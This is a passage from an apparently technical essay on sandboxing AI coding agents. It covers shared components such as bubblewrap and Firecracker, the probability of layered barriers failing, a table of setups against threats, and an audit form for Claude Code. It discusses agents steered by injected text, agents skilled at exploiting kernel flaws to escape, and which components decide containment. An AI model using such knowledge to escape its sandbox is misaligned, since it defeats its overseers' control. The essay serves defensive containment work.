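*AI Code Sandboxes* counts about 3,500 published flaws in the Linux kernel over the period it covers, roughly 300 times as many as in the five sandbox engines it examined combined, which implies about a dozen for the engines. The ratio exaggerates the difference in safety. The kernel is much larger, more people examine it, and since early 2024 its developers have given a CVE number, the public identifier for a flaw, to almost any fix that might affect security. An engine may have no published flaws only because nobody has studied it.

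The comparison is more helpful for seeing which kernel flaws each design exposes. A container exposes every flaw that an unprivileged program can trigger, while gVisor exposes few through system calls. For microVMs, *AI Code Sandboxes* claims that a flaw in the host kernel leads to an escape only if the monitor also has a flaw. The October escape from Firecracker, which went through the host kernel's networking code, is an exception.

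The length of time a component has been exposed to attack is a useful correction to its flaw count. Firecracker and gVisor both became public in 2018, and large clouds have used them to run untrusted code ever since. But age is evidence of security only for the parts that people have attacked, in a configuration like the user's.

### Independent suppliers

On Linux, Claude Code and Codex both use bubblewrap for sandboxing, so a flaw in its code could affect both products. A developer who runs both therefore can't count on their sandboxes failing independently. Such a flaw may also need two fixes, because Claude Code uses the Linux distribution's copy of bubblewrap, while OpenAI has to update the copy of the source it added to the Codex repository in February 2026.

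Hosted services also share components. Prasakis notes that E2B and Vercel Sandbox, two commercial platforms for running agents, both use Firecracker. A customer who moves from one to the other trusts a different company's control plane but still depends on Firecracker. The useful measure is therefore how many suppliers would have to fail or be corrupted before a security guarantee fails.

### The arithmetic of chains and barriers

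Some simple probability shows why shared components matter so much. All the numbers here are invented, because nobody has reliable ones.

Suppose a promise depends on *n* components, any of which can break it alone, and each has a probability *p* of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the promise breaks with probability

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

With ten components and *p* = 2%, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. With five components it is about 10%. A shorter list helps if the components are equally risky.

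Trusted components are seldom equally likely to fail. Suppose one has a 20% chance of failing and nine others have a 1% chance each. The chance that at least one fails, breaking the sandbox's promise, is about 27%. Removing one of the nine lowers it to 26%, while halving the weak component's risk lowers it to 18%. The developer therefore gains much more by finding and fixing the weakest component than by removing a reliable one.

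Barriers work differently. The read rule and the proxy both protect the SSH key, so the key leaks only if both fail. If each has an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of a leak is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

Now suppose both barriers also depend on one kernel, which fails with a probability of 2% and takes both with it. The probability of a leak becomes

*0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 3%*

That is three times the first estimate, and it would stay at 2% or more even if both barriers were perfect. A shared supplier has the same effect. Anthropic provides both the wrapper and the proxy in Claude Code's sandbox, so one hijacked release could defeat both the file limit and the network limit.

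Two barriers that share no code or supplier may still not be independent, because the same attacker faces both. Suppose half of all attackers get through each barrier 19% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. Each barrier fails 10% of the time on average, but both fail together 1.8% of the time, nearly twice the 1% you would get by multiplying the two averages.

Assuming that failures are independent is much safer for a chain than for barriers. In the chain of ten, the chance that at least one component fails can't exceed 10 × 2%, or 20%, however the failures are related. For two barriers that each fail 10% of the time, the chance that both fail together could be anything up to 10%. Anyone who multiplies small probabilities to argue that a layered sandbox is safe should first identify what the layers share.

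### Four setups against four threats

The value of *p* depends on the threat. A kernel flaw that takes an expert weeks to exploit has almost no chance of causing trouble when an agent only makes mistakes. The developer should therefore decide which threat concerns her before comparing products.

The table compares a shared-kernel wrapper such as Claude Code's, a local microVM with a proxy on the host such as Docker Sandboxes, a sandbox on a provider's servers, and a pair of confidential machines such as Airlock. The entries are for setups she has configured sensibly, with exceptions switched off. Each cell lists the component most likely to determine whether her promises hold.

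| Threat | Wrapper on the laptop | Local microVM | Hosted sandbox | Confidential machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless agent | File rules in the settings | Workspace mount | Tokens she gives the sandbox | File policy |
| Agent steered by injected text | Filtering proxy's allowlist | Host proxy's destination and credential rules | Provider's network controls | Supervisor's network policy |
| Agent skilled at finding flaws | Host kernel | Hypervisor and the host code behind its devices | Provider's separation between customers | Airlock machine's device servers and the firmware |
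| Corrupted supplier | Agent program | Sandbox's background service | Control plane | Verifier's expected measurements |

*A careless agent* doesn't try to get around a limit, so any limit that works will stop it. The wrapper on the laptop is the cheapest choice and seems good enough if she commits her work often, since the agent can still ruin the project itself. None of the four boundaries protects remote resources. *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a guide to scoring sandboxes, points out that deleting a cloud resource is a network operation, which isolation on the user's machine doesn't prevent. If the agent holds a token that can delete the company's database, the token's permissions matter more than the sandbox. This is clearest in a hosted sandbox, where the agent can't reach the laptop's files anyway.

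When the threat is *injected text*, the network component matters most in all four setups. NVIDIA's guidance treats injected text as the main threat to coding agents, and it requires network limits but only recommends a separate kernel. That ranking is based on the experience of NVIDIA's testers, not on measurement, but it agrees with Red Hat's test, in which the virtual machine alone leaked secrets.

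The microVM has a modest advantage against this threat if its proxy also keeps credentials out of the sandbox. A wrapper with a short allowlist and no readable secrets is nearly as good. Approvals can undo the protection of either one. NVIDIA advises asking the user every time an action would break a limit, and says that approving an action once and allowing it from then on "is not an adequate control". Confidential machines add little protection here, because a misled agent can still misuse a server that the policy allows.

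*An agent skilled at finding flaws* is the best reason to stop sharing the host's kernel with the sandbox. A microVM exposes much less of the host, but after the escapes of August and October 2026, the user should also remove unneeded devices and patch the host quickly.

A hosted sandbox protects her laptop even better, but she should upload only what the task needs and give the agent no valuable tokens. According to Abdollahi and colleagues, an agent running with Airlock should have none of the user's credentials, even if it reaches the network without going through the Airlock machine. That would be the strongest protection of the four, but nobody has tested it by attacking it on real hardware with the necessary features.

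*A corrupted supplier* can defeat every setup, so the choice is mostly which supplier to trust. If the developer moves from the wrapper to the microVM, the agent program runs inside the boundary. She no longer has to trust the agent's publisher with her laptop, but she now has to trust the sandbox's publisher with it. If she uses a hosted sandbox, she also has to trust the provider.

Confidential machines are the only setup designed to withstand a malicious host, but a corrupted supplier can bypass their protection if it also provides the measurements the verifier checks against. Stored files need separate protection. Abdollahi and colleagues say their design doesn't by itself stop someone from altering stored data or restoring an old copy.

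For most work on familiar code, a careful wrapper with narrowly scoped tokens is reasonable. A local microVM is worth the extra trouble for code from strangers, and a hosted sandbox or a spare machine suits security testing, where the agent's task is to find flaws. A user can also run a wrapper inside a microVM, a combination that withstood both of Red Hat's attacks.

### An audit form

*Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* provides questions about seven layers of defence. Under one of its scoring rules, which is worth adopting, a sandbox with an escape hatch, such as a setting that lets commands run outside it, scores only 1 out of 4 for strength at the affected layer. The guide treats scores based on documents and source code as preliminary. Its questions cover how each limit works but not who built the sandbox or who can update it, so the form below adds questions about both.

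The developer has filled it in for Claude Code's shell sandbox on her Debian laptop. She uses strict mode, has no excluded commands, and passes her policy with `--settings`. The project is an ordinary web shop.

| Question | Answer for this setup | What she does about it |
|---|---|---|
| What must the sandbox guarantee? | Commands change nothing outside the project, send it only to approved servers, can't read or use her secrets, and contact nobody else | Keeps this list with the policy |
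| Which threats does she expect? | A careless agent and injected text | Uses another setup for security testing |
| Do the promises hold if everything works? | Yes for shell commands, if she denies access to keys and removes tokens from the environment | Adds separate rules for the built-in file tools, and reviews build files |
| Which component decides the outcome? | The file rules and the proxy's allowlist | Reviews both first |
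| What do the two barriers share? | Anthropic's wrapper, bubblewrap and the kernel | Treats them as one barrier against a skilled attacker |
| How much of the kernel can commands reach? | Nearly every system call | Installs kernel updates and restarts promptly |
| What runs outside with her full rights? | Claude Code, the wrapper, the proxy, hooks and local MCP servers | Removes hooks and servers she doesn't use |
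| Does bubblewrap have administrator rights? | Only if it is setuid root | Checks with `ls -l` |
| Can a command leave the sandbox? | No, because strict mode is on and nothing is excluded | Checks this again if a tool stops working |
| What happens if a part is missing? | `failIfUnavailable` stops Claude Code if the sandbox can't start, but probably not if only the socket filter is missing | Confirms that the filter is present |
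| Who built each part? | Debian's packages are traceable, but who compiled the socket filter's helper is unclear | Compiles the helper herself |
| Who has audited it? | No published audit known | Reads the published flaw reports |
| Who can change it? | Debian and Anthropic | Uses automatic security updates for Debian and the "stable" channel for Claude Code |
| Can it exhaust the laptop? | None of her promises covers this, and a runaway test could fill the disk | Accepts the risk |
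| Which test must fail? | Creating a file in her home directory and contacting an unlisted server | Asks Claude to try both after each update |
| Decision | Rely on it for everyday work on this project | Reviews the form when the threat, the policy or a supplier changes |
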